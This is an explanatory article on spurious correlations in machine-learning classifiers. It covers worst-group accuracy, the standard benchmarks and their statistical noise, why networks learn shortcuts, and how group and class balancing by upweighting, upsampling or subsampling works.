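# Spurious correlations and worst-group accuracy: when simple data balancing matches robust-training methods

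## Spurious correlations, groups and worst-group accuracy

A spurious correlation in machine learning is an association between the correct answer and an incidental property of the input, one that holds in the training data but not everywhere the system will be used. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, can rely on such an association and do well on average, yet fail on most of the inputs that break the pattern. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) give two real examples in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*. Chest X-ray classifiers relied on physical features of the scanner and then did poorly at new hospitals. Hate-speech detectors relied on dialect and produced a disproportionate number of false alarms.

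Most studies divide the test examples into groups and measure the problem by worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any group. Many training methods, some of them elaborate, are designed to raise this number. A rival view is that it works about as well to simply balance the data, so that rare kinds of example carry as much weight as common ones. Comparing the two approaches requires some care about how the groups are defined and how far the score can be trusted.

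### Labels, attributes and groups

Each example has an input $x$, such as a photograph, and a label $y$, the category that the classifier should output. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, treat the input as the product of core features and attributes. Core features predict the label everywhere; for telling waterbirds from landbirds, the shape of the bird would be one. Attributes are the other properties of the input, such as the scenery behind the bird. An attribute $a$ is spurious when it goes with the label in the training data without determining it. Bayes' theorem then splits the probability of a label into three factors:

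$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y)$$

The first factor is the evidence from the core features. The second captures the spurious correlation and exceeds 1 when the attribute is more common among examples with label $y$ than it is overall. The third is the base rate of the label. A classifier that learns all three from its training data will make errors when the second or third changes, even though the relationship between the core features and the label stays the same.

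A group is the set of examples that share a label and a value of the spurious attribute, so two labels and two attribute values give four groups. Groups where the correlation holds are called majority groups, and the rest are minority groups.

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It chooses the model parameters $\theta$ that give the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples, where the loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct label:

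$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

This formula does not take groups into account, so a group with 1% of the examples contributes 1% of the terms. Modern networks are usually overparameterised, meaning they are large enough to fit every training example, including rare ones, so accuracy on the training data reveals little about accuracy on new examples. Researchers therefore hold back two more sets of examples. They use the validation set to choose settings such as the learning rate and when to stop training, and the test set to compute the final score.

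### The two accuracies

Write $\text{Acc}_g$ for the fraction of test examples in group $g$ that the classifier labels correctly, and $p_g$ for the share of group $g$ in the population of interest. Then

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{avg}}=\sum_{g}p_g\,\text{Acc}_g,\qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{worst}}=\min_{g}\ \text{Acc}_g$$

Worst-group accuracy, unlike average accuracy, does not depend on the group shares $p_g$, and it can also be read as the lowest accuracy over all mixtures of the groups. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) look for the mixture of groups with the highest expected loss. Expected loss is linear in the proportions, so it reaches its maximum when the population consists of a single group. The same reasoning applies to accuracy, so a classifier with a worst-group accuracy of 80% gets at least 80% right on any mixture of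 those groups.

The guarantee covers only changes in the proportions of the groups. It assumes that waterbirds on land look the same at test time as in training, so it does not cover a bird photographed against a car park.

### Four standard benchmarks

Four datasets carry much of the literature. Each has one label to predict and one attribute that researchers have singled out as spurious.

| Benchmark | Label | Training examples, by attribute | |
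|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird | Land background: 3,498 | Water background: 184 |
| | Waterbird | Land background: 56 | Water background: 1,057 |
| CelebA | Not blond | Woman: 71,629 | Man: 66,874 |
| | Blond | Woman: 22,880 | Man: 1,387 |
| MultiNLI | Contradiction | No negation: 57,498 | Negation: 11,158 |
| | Entailment | No negation: 67,376 | Negation: 1,521 |
| | Neutral | No negation: 66,630 | Negation: 1,992 |
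| CivilComments (coarse) | Not toxic | No identity: 148,186 | Identity: 90,337 |
| | Toxic | No identity: 12,731 | Identity: 17,784 |

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset that Sagawa and colleagues made by pasting birds from an existing collection of labelled photographs onto scenes of ocean, lake or forest. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and every other species counts as a landbird. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so the smallest group is the 56 waterbirds on land. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) gives the same counts but swaps "land" and "water" for both birds and backgrounds, so it lists the 56 as landbirds on water. *Mind the GAP* (2024) and *SAGE* (2026) give the counts under the original names.

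CelebA consists of celebrity portraits. The task is to predict whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious attribute is the person's sex as recorded in the dataset. About 24% of the women in the training set are blond, compared with 2% of the men. The majority and minority labels fit less neatly here than in Waterbirds because the rule "woman, therefore blond" fails for the largest group, women who are not blond.

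MultiNLI is a collection of sentence pairs. The classifier must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). In the training data, which crowd workers produced, negation words are strongly correlated with contradiction. Contradictions make up 76% of the pairs whose second sentence contains a negation word and 30% of the other pairs.

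CivilComments contains reader comments on online articles, each labeled by whether raters found it toxic. The spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity: male, female, LGBT, Black, white, Christian, Muslim or another religion. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) treats this attribute as spurious because toxic comments mention these identities more often than neutral ones do. The counts in the table are for a coarse version that merges the eight identities into a single yes-or-no attribute.

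### A classifier that reads only the background

Suppose a Waterbirds classifier ignores the bird and predicts "waterbird" for every water background and "landbird" for every land background. On the training set, it correctly classifies all 3,498 landbirds on land and all 1,057 waterbirds on water, which is 4,555 of 4,795 images, or 95.0%. It misclassifies the other 240, which make up the two minority groups, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

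The failure barely lowers average accuracy because the minority groups are so small. If the classifier were fixed to recognise every waterbird on land, its average accuracy would rise by 1.2 points, but its worst-group accuracy would still be 0% because it would still misclassify every landbird on water.

Real networks fall between this caricature and a classifier that uses only the bird. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network by ERM until it fitted the training data almost perfectly in every group. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% on its worst group. A classifier in *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) has a similar gap, correctly classifying 97.3% of landbirds on land but 56.5% of waterbirds on land.

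The same exercise gives a different result on the other benchmarks. The table below compares the best constant guess with the best guess from the spurious attribute alone, both computed from the training counts.

| Benchmark | Best constant guess | Best guess from the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 76.8% | 95.0% |
| CelebA | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| MultiNLI | 33.4% | 38.1% |
| CivilComments (coarse) | 88.7% | 88.7% |

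Waterbirds is the only one of these four datasets in which the attribute alone nearly solves the task. Most women in CelebA are not blond, so a classifier that knows only the person's sex does best by always answering "not blond". Most comments in CivilComments that mention an identity are harmless, so a classifier that knows only whether a comment mentions one does best by always answering "harmless". Negation words help in MultiNLI, but only 7% of the sentence pairs contain one.

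Yang and colleagues reach a related conclusion by sorting datasets according to which factor of the probability is skewed. Of the four standard benchmarks for spurious correlation, they list only Waterbirds and CelebA under that heading. They place MultiNLI under attribute imbalance, where some attribute values are rare, and CivilComments under both attribute and class imbalance.

Attribute-only accuracy is a crude guide, though, since an attribute that cannot decide a case alone can still tip a close one. Bell and colleagues built a statistic that depends on an actual trained model. They train one network by ERM and a second copy with each example's loss weighted inversely to the size of its group, which removes the incentive to use the shortcut. Then they compare how well the two explain the labels of the worst test group:

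$$K=\log\frac{P(\text{labels of worst group}\mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{labels of worst group}\mid \text{ERM model})}$$

A high $K$ means that the correlation is a large part of what makes the task hard. $K$ is 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds, 1.00 for CivilComments and −0.15 for MultiNLI. By this measure, the correlation does the most damage in CelebA, even though sex alone predicts no better there than a constant guess. CivilComments also looks more like a real case of spurious correlation than Yang and colleagues' sorting suggests, while MultiNLI does badly on both $K$ and their sorting. MultiNLI also fails a test that Bell and colleagues call convergent validity, which is that benchmarks with similar $K$ should rank methods similarly. A low $K$ could reflect a weak remedy rather than a harmless correlation, because the second model relies on reweighting, but Bell and colleagues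 report almost identical results when they repeat the calculation with group DRO, which trains on the loss of the worst group.

### Somebody has to name the groups

Computing worst-group accuracy requires deciding which attribute matters and labelling every test example with it. Waterbirds needs no extra labelling, because the makers of the dataset chose each background. For most real data, researchers have to suspect the right attribute beforehand and pay annotators to label it. A classifier can score well on all four Waterbirds groups and still depend on another property that no one has recorded, such as the lighting.

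The labelling can also be rough. Sagawa and colleagues count a MultiNLI pair as containing negation if the second sentence includes "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". *Mind the GAP* illustrates the group "contradiction without negations" with a sentence that contains "can't". Idrissi and colleagues sensibly kept the short list so that their results would be comparable with earlier ones, but it leaves some pairs with negation in the "no negation" groups.

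Worst-group accuracy also depends on how finely the groups are divided. A group's accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies on its parts, so splitting a group can lower the worst-group accuracy or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it. For CivilComments, *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (2024) trains with the four coarse groups and evaluates on sixteen, one for each pairing of an identity with a label. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) also uses sixteen and notes that they overlap, since one comment can mention several identities. Neither scheme has a separate group for comments that mention, for example, both Muslims and women, so a failure confined to such comments could go unnoticed.

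The worst group is not always the smallest. In MultiNLI, the smallest group is entailment pairs with negation, but *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that standard models tend to do worst on neutral pairs with negation.

### How noisy the score is

Worst-group accuracy often comes from a few hundred examples. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) states the general rule: the variance of a score measured on one group typically shrinks in proportion to one over the number of examples in it. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent examples, the standard error is

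$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p=0.85$ and the test-set sizes in *Mind the GAP*, this gives the following.

| Benchmark | Smallest test group | Examples | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds, on either background | 642 each | 1.4 points | ±2.8 |
| CelebA | Blond men | 180 | 2.7 points | ±5.2 |
| MultiNLI | Entailment with negation | 886 | 1.2 points | ±2.4 |

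CelebA has nearly 20,000 test images, but its worst-group accuracy is measured on only 180 of them. If two methods made errors independently, their worst-group accuracies would have to differ by about 7 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. In practice, two networks tend to misclassify the same images, so comparing them image by image can detect a smaller difference. Even so, a lead of two or three points on CelebA is weak evidence that one method is better.

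The size of the smallest group in CivilComments depends on the version of the data. Yang and colleagues use a version with 71,854 test comments, in which the smallest group makes up 0.7% of the training set. If its share of the test set is the same, the group has around 490 test comments, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points.

Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation and test sets to measure the rare groups better. With the 95-to-5 skew of the training data, the test set would hold only about 64 waterbirds on land, and the standard error of accuracy on that group would be about 4.5 points. The validation set would hold 13. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that choosing settings by worst-group accuracy would probably be harder and noisier with a skewed validation set, which is what most practitioners have. In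 this respect, the benchmark makes every method that needs careful tuning look better than it would in practice.

Taking a minimum also biases the result downward. If a classifier is truly 85% accurate on both groups of waterbirds, the lower of the two measured accuracies will average about 84.2% because of sampling noise. The effect can be larger with sixteen groups.

None of this includes variation between training runs. Idrissi and colleagues trained each configuration five times, varying the order of the data and the initial weights of the last layer, among other things. They found standard deviations in worst-group accuracy from 0.2 to 7.7 points, depending on the method and dataset. Averaging over runs reduces that variation, but not the error that comes from evaluating on the same 180 blond men in every run.

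### Why not average over a balanced test set

An alternative is to average accuracy over the $m$ groups with equal weight, $\frac{1}{m}\sum_g \text{Acc}_g$, which Yang and colleagues call adjusted accuracy. This would reveal the background-only classifier's failure, since its accuracies of 100% on two groups and 0% on the other two average to 50%. But high accuracy in one group can offset low accuracy in another. A classifier with accuracies of 100%, 100%, 100% and 60% has a higher mean than one with 85% on every group (90% against 85%), but a much lower minimum.

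The Waterbirds test set is balanced within each kind of bird, but it contains 4,510 landbirds and 1,284 waterbirds, so a plain average over it is neither the adjusted accuracy nor the accuracy expected on data like the training set. Sagawa and colleagues compute the accuracy of each group and weight the results by the groups' shares of the training set. This gives the background-only classifier an average of 95%, whereas a plain average over the same test images would be 50%. Average accuracies for Waterbirds are comparable only between papers that use the same weighting, but the weighting doesn't affect worst-group accuracy.

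Worst-group accuracy also does not measure precision, the share of a classifier's predictions of a class that are correct. Every group contains examples of only one label, so the score measures only how often the classifier recognises true members of a class. A CelebA classifier with 85% accuracy on both groups of men in the test set would identify 153 of the 180 blond men but also label about 1,130 of the 7,535 other men blond, so only 12% of the men it labelled blond would be blond. Yang and colleagues found that, across the models they trained, higher worst-group accuracy tended to come with lower worst-case precision, which is the precision for the class where it is lowest.

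### Relation to fairness

When the spurious attribute is a person's sex or religion rather than the background of a photograph, worst-group accuracy resembles a fairness measure. Yang and colleagues state that when groups depend only on a demographic attribute, maximising worst-group performance is the same objective as minimax fairness, which judges a system by how well it performs for the group it serves worst.

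The standard benchmarks also split the groups by label, and with two labels the group accuracies correspond to standard error rates. Accuracy on toxic comments that mention Muslims is the rate at which the classifier catches such comments, and accuracy on harmless comments that mention Muslims is one minus its false-alarm rate. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of these accuracies across all groups. Another criterion, equalised odds, requires the rates to be equal across social groups. A system with 99% accuracy for one social group and 85% for another can have a higher worst-group accuracy than a system with 84% for both, but it violates equalised odds.

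A low score can point to a real harm. The CivilComments classifier in *Fisher-Glass Learning* does worst on non-toxic comments that mention a Black identity. Its accuracy on them is 44.0%, so it marks 56% of them as toxic. But the groups are based on what a comment mentions, not who wrote it, as *WILDS* (2020), the benchmark collection that supplies this version of the dataset, states explicitly. A moderation system could treat every mention of Black people correctly and still delete too many comments by Black writers because of their dialect, and the accuracies for the sixteen groups would not show it.

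## Why networks learn the shortcut

A network trained by ERM on Waterbirds can lower its average loss by using either the background or the bird, and the loss does not measure which one it uses. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) calls a rule based on the background a shortcut, meaning a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding test conditions.

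"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" (Geirhos et al., 2020) gives the example of a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but was no better than random guessing when position no longer matched the label. At least three rules fit the training pictures, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A network using any of these rules would do well on a test set with the same layout, so its score wouldn't show which rule it had learned.

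Geirhos and colleagues attribute the outcome to the combination of the network's architecture, the training data, the loss and the optimisation method. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, could not have used position in this way. Saying that a network learns the easiest solution explains little without a separate measure of easiness. Unlike the stars and moons data, the Waterbirds training set contains 240 counterexamples to the background rule, so an explanation also has to show why a network comes to depend on a rule that its training data contradict.

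### The first gradient step

Gradient descent changes a model's weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest. A toy problem that Idrissi and colleagues adapted from earlier work is simple enough that we can calculate the first step by hand.

The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The core attribute always equals the label, while the spurious attribute has a correlation of 0.8 with it, so the two agree in 90% of the training examples. The model receives each attribute with a little random noise, multiplied by a scale of 4 for the spurious feature and 1 for the core feature. Its output is $f(x)=w_{\text{spu}}x_{\text{spu}}+w_{\text{core}}x_{\text{core}}$, and it predicts the sign of that output. For logistic regression, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-yf(x)})$ and the direction of the step is

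$$-\nabla_w L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{1+e^{\,y_if(x_i)}}\;y_i x_i$$

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label. With all weights at zero, it is ½ for every example, so the first step depends only on the average product of each feature with the label. That average is $4\times0.8=3.2$ for the spurious feature and $1\times1=1$ for the core feature. With a learning rate $\eta$, the new weights are

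$$w_{\text{spu}}=\tfrac{\eta}{2}\cdot 3.2=1.6\,\eta,\qquad w_{\text{core}}=\tfrac{\eta}{2}\cdot 1=0.5\,\eta$$

Each feature's contribution to the output is its weight times its size, which gives $1.6\eta\times4=6.4\eta$ for the spurious feature and $0.5\eta$ for the core feature. The spurious contribution is 12.8 times as large because a feature's scale affects both its weight and its input value, while its correlation with the label affects only its weight. If the scales were equal, the core feature would contribute more, by a ratio of 1 to 0.8.

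For a majority example, the two contributions add up to $6.9\eta$ in favour of the correct label. For a minority example, they oppose each other and leave $5.9\eta$ in favour of the wrong label, so the model misclassifies it at any learning rate. With these scales, the spurious feature makes the larger contribution whenever its correlation with the label exceeds 1/16, which corresponds to agreement in just over 53% of examples.

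The second step weakens the signal from the majority. If $\eta=0.1$, the probability assigned to the wrong label falls from 0.50 to 0.33 for majority examples and rises to 0.64 for minority examples. The push on the core weight falls from 0.50 to 0.36, even though the model still makes little use of the core feature.

With only these two features, further training would eventually undo the spurious feature's lead, because only the core feature can lower the loss on both groups. But the toy problem also has 1,200 noise features of scale 20, which the ratio of 12.8 leaves out. These features have no real relation to the label, yet an overparameterised model can use them to memorise the minority examples. In Idrissi and colleagues' simulation, the ERM model memorised those examples and kept relying on the spurious feature for the others.

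### Simplicity bias

A feature can be easy to learn because of its scale or its simplicity. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. If the feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, the boundary needs one piece. If the classes alternate in five bands along the feature's axis, the boundary needs four.

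Their main synthetic dataset had one linear feature and 49 complex features with five bands each. Any one of these features alone predicted the label perfectly. After training, they shuffled the values of selected features among the test examples to break the link with the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the networks' performance to chance, while shuffling all 49 complex features had no effect. The result held with 249 complex features. Networks trained without the linear feature reached 100% accuracy using the complex ones, so neither network size nor the amount of data had prevented the original networks from learning them.

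Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in images they made by placing a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck, always pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy from the digit alone, and randomising the photographs did not change their outputs. One of these networks, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone.

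Another experiment is closer to Waterbirds because the simple feature was less accurate than the complex ones. Shah and colleagues added noise to the linear feature so that it could predict at most 95% of labels, and combined it with seven-band features that predicted all of them. The networks relied only on the noisy feature, even after a search over four training settings, and reached test accuracies of 94.0% to 94.9%. Their training accuracy was 98.4% or higher, so they must have fitted many of the ambiguous training examples in a way that did not carry over to new ones.

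Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer, trained on one linear feature, one three-band feature and many noise features. In a three-band feature, one class lies in the middle and the other on both sides. After a fixed number of gradient steps, the weights on the linear feature are larger than those on the three-band feature by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs. The calculation for the first step suggests that this happens because, if the two sides are equally common, the three-band feature's average product with the label is zero, so a linear model gives it no weight.

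The evidence comes from datasets that the researchers built to contain one simple feature and several complex ones. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, attribute the reliance on such semi-synthetic data to the lack of a general definition of a feature. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that real spurious attributes are simple, but counting the linear pieces in a decision boundary offers no obvious way to judge whether a forest is simpler than a bird.

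### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for a process in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) developed the idea in *Gradient Starvation* for networks trained with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, whose two-class form is the logistic loss. Once a network classifies an example correctly and confidently from one feature, that example contributes almost nothing to the gradient, so its other features receive little training signal. The fall from 0.50 to 0.36 in the toy problem is the beginning of this process.

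To define it, let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the training data and $z_j^*$ the network's response to feature $j$ at the end of training. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}z_j^*}{\mathrm{d}(s_i^2)}<0$$

When one feature is strengthened, the trained network relies less on the other. Pezeshki and colleagues proved this for the weaker of two features when the same examples contain both. The proof assumes two classes, a slight overlap between the features, and a network so wide that its output is close to a linear function of its parameters.

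An experiment on points in a plane shows the effect. When a straight line could not separate the two classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were moved slightly, so that a line could separate the classes by a narrow margin, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

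A harder test used coloured digits. The task was to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could give at most 75% accuracy. Colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. ERM scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% in testing, while a network trained on grey images scored 73.0% in testing. However, colour predicted the training labels better than shape did, so any method that maximised training accuracy would have used it, whether or not starvation occurred.

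The remedy gives better evidence for the mechanism. Pezeshki and colleagues replaced weight decay with a penalty on the square of the network's outputs, which they call spectral decoupling. The penalty stops the network from becoming very confident, so examples it already classifies correctly keep contributing to the gradient. Test accuracy on the coloured digits rose to 68.4%. When they removed the digits and left only the colour, the network still followed the colour, but with less confidence than the ERM network. It had learned shape as well as colour. They caution that they used the test environment to choose the settings.

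On CelebA, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%. But the version used there had two settings for each class, which may also have compensated for the shortage of blond examples, so removing starvation may not explain the whole gain.

### Where the three accounts differ

All three accounts explain how a network can reach a low average loss while making poor use of a feature that would work for every group. They differ on what gives a feature its advantage. Geirhos and colleagues attribute it to the whole training set-up, Shah and colleagues to the number of pieces in the decision boundary, and Pezeshki and colleagues to the feature's strength in the training data.

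The toy problem separates simplicity from strength. Its spurious and core features each need only one linear piece, so the simplicity measure does not favour either. The spurious feature's lead comes entirely from its scale, which the measure of strength takes into account. In the stacked images, the digit and the photograph differ instead in how complicated a rule the network would need for each. Real backgrounds may have both advantages, but none of these experiments measures how much each contributes in Waterbirds.

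The accounts also differ on how complete the failure is. Shah and colleagues found networks whose outputs did not depend on the complex features at all, whereas gradient starvation can merely reduce a feature's influence. The ERM results on Waterbirds fit partial reliance on the core feature better, since worst-group accuracy was well above zero. Retraining the last layer can help answer the separate question of whether the network fails to learn the core feature or learns it but gives it too little weight.

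### Why using the background can lower the test loss

When the test data resemble the training data, a strong, easy feature may be all a network needs. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that gradient starvation protects against overfitting in this case. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) derived a related trade-off for linear regression with squared-error loss.

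In their model, the label depends only on the core part of the input, plus noise, but the spurious part is correlated with the core part. To measure reliance on the spurious part, they replace the core part with an independent one, as if pasting a truck over a boat while keeping the blue background. Reliance is the covariance between the model's output on this altered input and the original label:

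$$C=\operatorname{Cov}\big(f(\tilde x_{\text{core}},x_{\text{spu}}),\,y\big)$$

With more examples than inputs and no regularisation, least squares recovers the true weights apart from errors due to label noise, and the expected value of $C$ over that noise is zero. Ridge regularisation changes this by adding a penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$ on the size of the weights. Suppose there is one core and one spurious feature, each with variance 1, with correlation $\rho$ between them and a true weight of 1 on the core feature. With plentiful data, ridge regression gives

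$$w_{\text{core}}=\frac{1+\lambda-\rho^2}{(1+\lambda)^2-\rho^2},\qquad w_{\text{spu}}=\frac{\lambda\rho}{(1+\lambda)^2-\rho^2}$$

For $\rho=0.8$, the core and spurious weights are 1 and 0 without a penalty, 0.81 and 0.14 at $\lambda=0.1$, and 0.50 and 0.25 at $\lambda=0.6$, where reliance on the spurious feature peaks. Because the penalty squares the weights, two moderate weights incur a smaller penalty than one large weight. A very large penalty shrinks both weights towards zero, so the model stops relying on the spurious feature but also loses its ability to predict.

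Bombari and Mondelli connect simplicity to how a feature varies. A spurious feature is simple if most of its variation lies in a few directions, as when the pixels of a background change together. Their upper bound on $C$ rises with the largest variance in any direction, and falls as the spurious feature varies more independently of the core feature. A higher upper bound does not prove that reliance increases, but reliance did increase in their simulations. They also evened out the variation in the backgrounds of boat and truck photographs to different degrees, and the less they evened it out, the more the model relied on the background.

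They also proved that, with enough data and a core part whose components are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the penalty with the lowest ordinary test loss lies in a range where $C$ is positive and still rising with the penalty. A moderate penalty reduces overfitting to label noise, but it also moves weight onto the spurious feature, which still helps predict the label as long as boats usually appear on blue backgrounds. Someone who tunes the penalty by average validation loss will therefore select a model that relies on the background. If the correlation doesn't hold in the test data, a lower bound on the loss rises with $C$.

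Bombari and Mondelli found that an overparameterised two-layer network, unlike unpenalised regression, relied substantially on the spurious feature even when trained with almost no penalty. To explain this, they studied a random features model, in which the first layer keeps its random initial values and only the second is trained. When this model has many more parameters than training examples, its predictions approach those of linear regression with a positive ridge penalty, even if the actual penalty is zero. The size of this hidden penalty depends on the non-linear function between the layers. It was about 0.05 for tanh, a common choice, which led to clear reliance, and about 0.005 for a nearly linear function, which led to almost none.

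When training uses no explicit penalty, the formula for the hidden penalty does not contain the number of parameters, so once the model is wide enough for the theorem to apply, making it wider should not further increase its reliance on the spurious feature. The result covers squared-error regression with a fixed first layer, not deep classifiers that also learn their features. Still, it shows that reliance on a spurious feature need not come from the order in which the model learns features, since here it is a property of the final solution.

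### Hospitals and cameras

The chest X-ray failures mentioned earlier follow the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector, studied by Zech and colleagues in 2018, that worked on scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for example from a metal token visible on the scans. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the detector could predict reasonably well at those hospitals without learning much about the disease.

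Some shortcuts are invisible to people. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) investigated why vision encoders, which turn images into lists of features, carry information about the camera and how the image file was processed. They suspected that some kinds of subject tend to be photographed with particular cameras or saved with particular file settings. They measured the association between label and JPEG compression settings in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was only 0.047 in the version with about a thousand categories and 0.067 in the version with about 21,000. Encoders trained on the larger version were more sensitive to the settings, but the two versions also differ in other ways.

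Stojnić and colleagues dealt with that problem in a controlled experiment. They defined 22 combinations of JPEG settings and randomly assigned one to each category of the smaller ImageNet. They recompressed every training image, using its category's setting with a chosen probability and a random setting otherwise. As the probability rose, the networks' features contained more information about the compression. Accuracy fell on the original test images but rose on test images compressed in the same way as the training set. The features also contained more information about resizing and camera make, which the researchers had not tied to the labels.

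For camera settings, the researchers drew three training sets of 6.4 million captioned web photographs each, with associations of 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396 between the topic of the caption and the camera settings. Pictures of football, for instance, tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Networks trained on the set with the strongest association were the most easily misled by camera differences and the worst at recognising the content of images.

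Blurring training images, changing their colours and converting some to grey made the networks less sensitive to these traces. With these changes, accuracy rose from 34.5% to 37.7% on a test set of artistic renditions and from 26.4% to 30.0% on one of sketches. The changes may also have helped in other ways, for example by making colour less useful. Unlike balancing groups, they did not require labels for the camera or compression settings of the training images.

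## How balancing works: upweighting, upsampling and subsampling

Balancing changes how much each training image counts without altering the image itself, as blurring or recolouring would. The justification is a statistical identity that turns an average over one distribution into an average over another.

### The importance-weighting identity

Let $p_{\text{tr}}(x,y)$ be the probability of an example in the training distribution and $p_{\text{te}}(x,y)$ its probability in the test distribution. The importance weight of the example is the second divided by the first. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, derive the identity by writing out the weighted average and cancelling the training probability:

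$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{tr}}\!\left[\frac{p_{\text{te}}(x,y)}{p_{\text{tr}}(x,y)}\,\ell\big(f(x),y\big)\right]=\int \frac{p_{\text{te}}}{p_{\text{tr}}}\;\ell\;p_{\text{tr}}\,dx\,dy=\int \ell\;p_{\text{te}}\,dx\,dy=\mathbb{E}_{\text{te}}\big[\ell\big(f(x),y\big)\big]$$

An example that is half as common in training as in testing therefore counts twice. The identity holds only if every kind of test example has some chance of appearing in training. If the Waterbirds training set had no waterbirds on land, reweighting could not make up for their absence.

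For groups, the weights are easy to find. Suppose that the examples within each group look the same in training and testing, so that only the proportions of the groups change. Everything in the ratio then cancels except the group shares. If group $g$ has $n_g$ of the $n$ training examples and makes up a share $q_g$ of the test distribution, its weight is $q_g$ divided by $n_g/n$. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, use this ratio of population share to sampling share. For a test set with $m$ groups of equal size, $q_g=1/m$ and

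$$w_g=\frac{1/m}{n_g/n}=\frac{n}{m\,n_g},\qquad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_{g(i)}\,\ell_i=\frac1m\sum_{g}\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell_i$$

*Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (Kumar and Rose, 2026) gives the same weight and notes that the resulting loss is the unweighted average of the groups' losses. In Waterbirds, each of the 56 waterbirds on land gets a weight of 21.4, and each of the 3,498 landbirds on land gets 0.34.

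So group balancing minimizes the loss equivalent of adjusted accuracy, whereas group DRO minimizes the worst group's loss by changing the group weights during training.

### The three methods as algorithms

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, describe two common ways to use the identity: multiplying the losses by the weights (upweighting) and resampling the data. Resampling can mean repeating rare examples (upsampling) or discarding common ones (subsampling). All three methods work on $k$ categories with $n_c$ examples in category $c$. The categories are the labels for class balancing and the groups for group balancing.

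Upweighting changes the loss:

1. Give every example in category $c$ the weight $n/(k\,n_c)$.
2. Draw batches as in ordinary training.
3. Multiply each example's loss by its weight before computing the gradient.

Upsampling changes the batches:

1. Pick a category at random, each with probability $1/k$.
2. Draw one example at random from that category, leaving it available for later draws.
3. Repeat until the batch is full, then use the ordinary loss.

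Subsampling changes the dataset:

1. Find the size of the smallest category.
2. Keep that many random examples from every category and discard the rest, once, before training starts.
3. Train as usual on what remains.

Idrissi and colleagues tested upsampling and subsampling, but not upweighting. Their abbreviations are common in later papers, but "RW" is misleading. It stands for "reweighting", although the method changes only how often each example is drawn.

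| | By class | By group |
|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | RWY | RWG |
| Subsampling | SUBY | SUBG |
| Labels needed for training | Class only | Class and spurious attribute |

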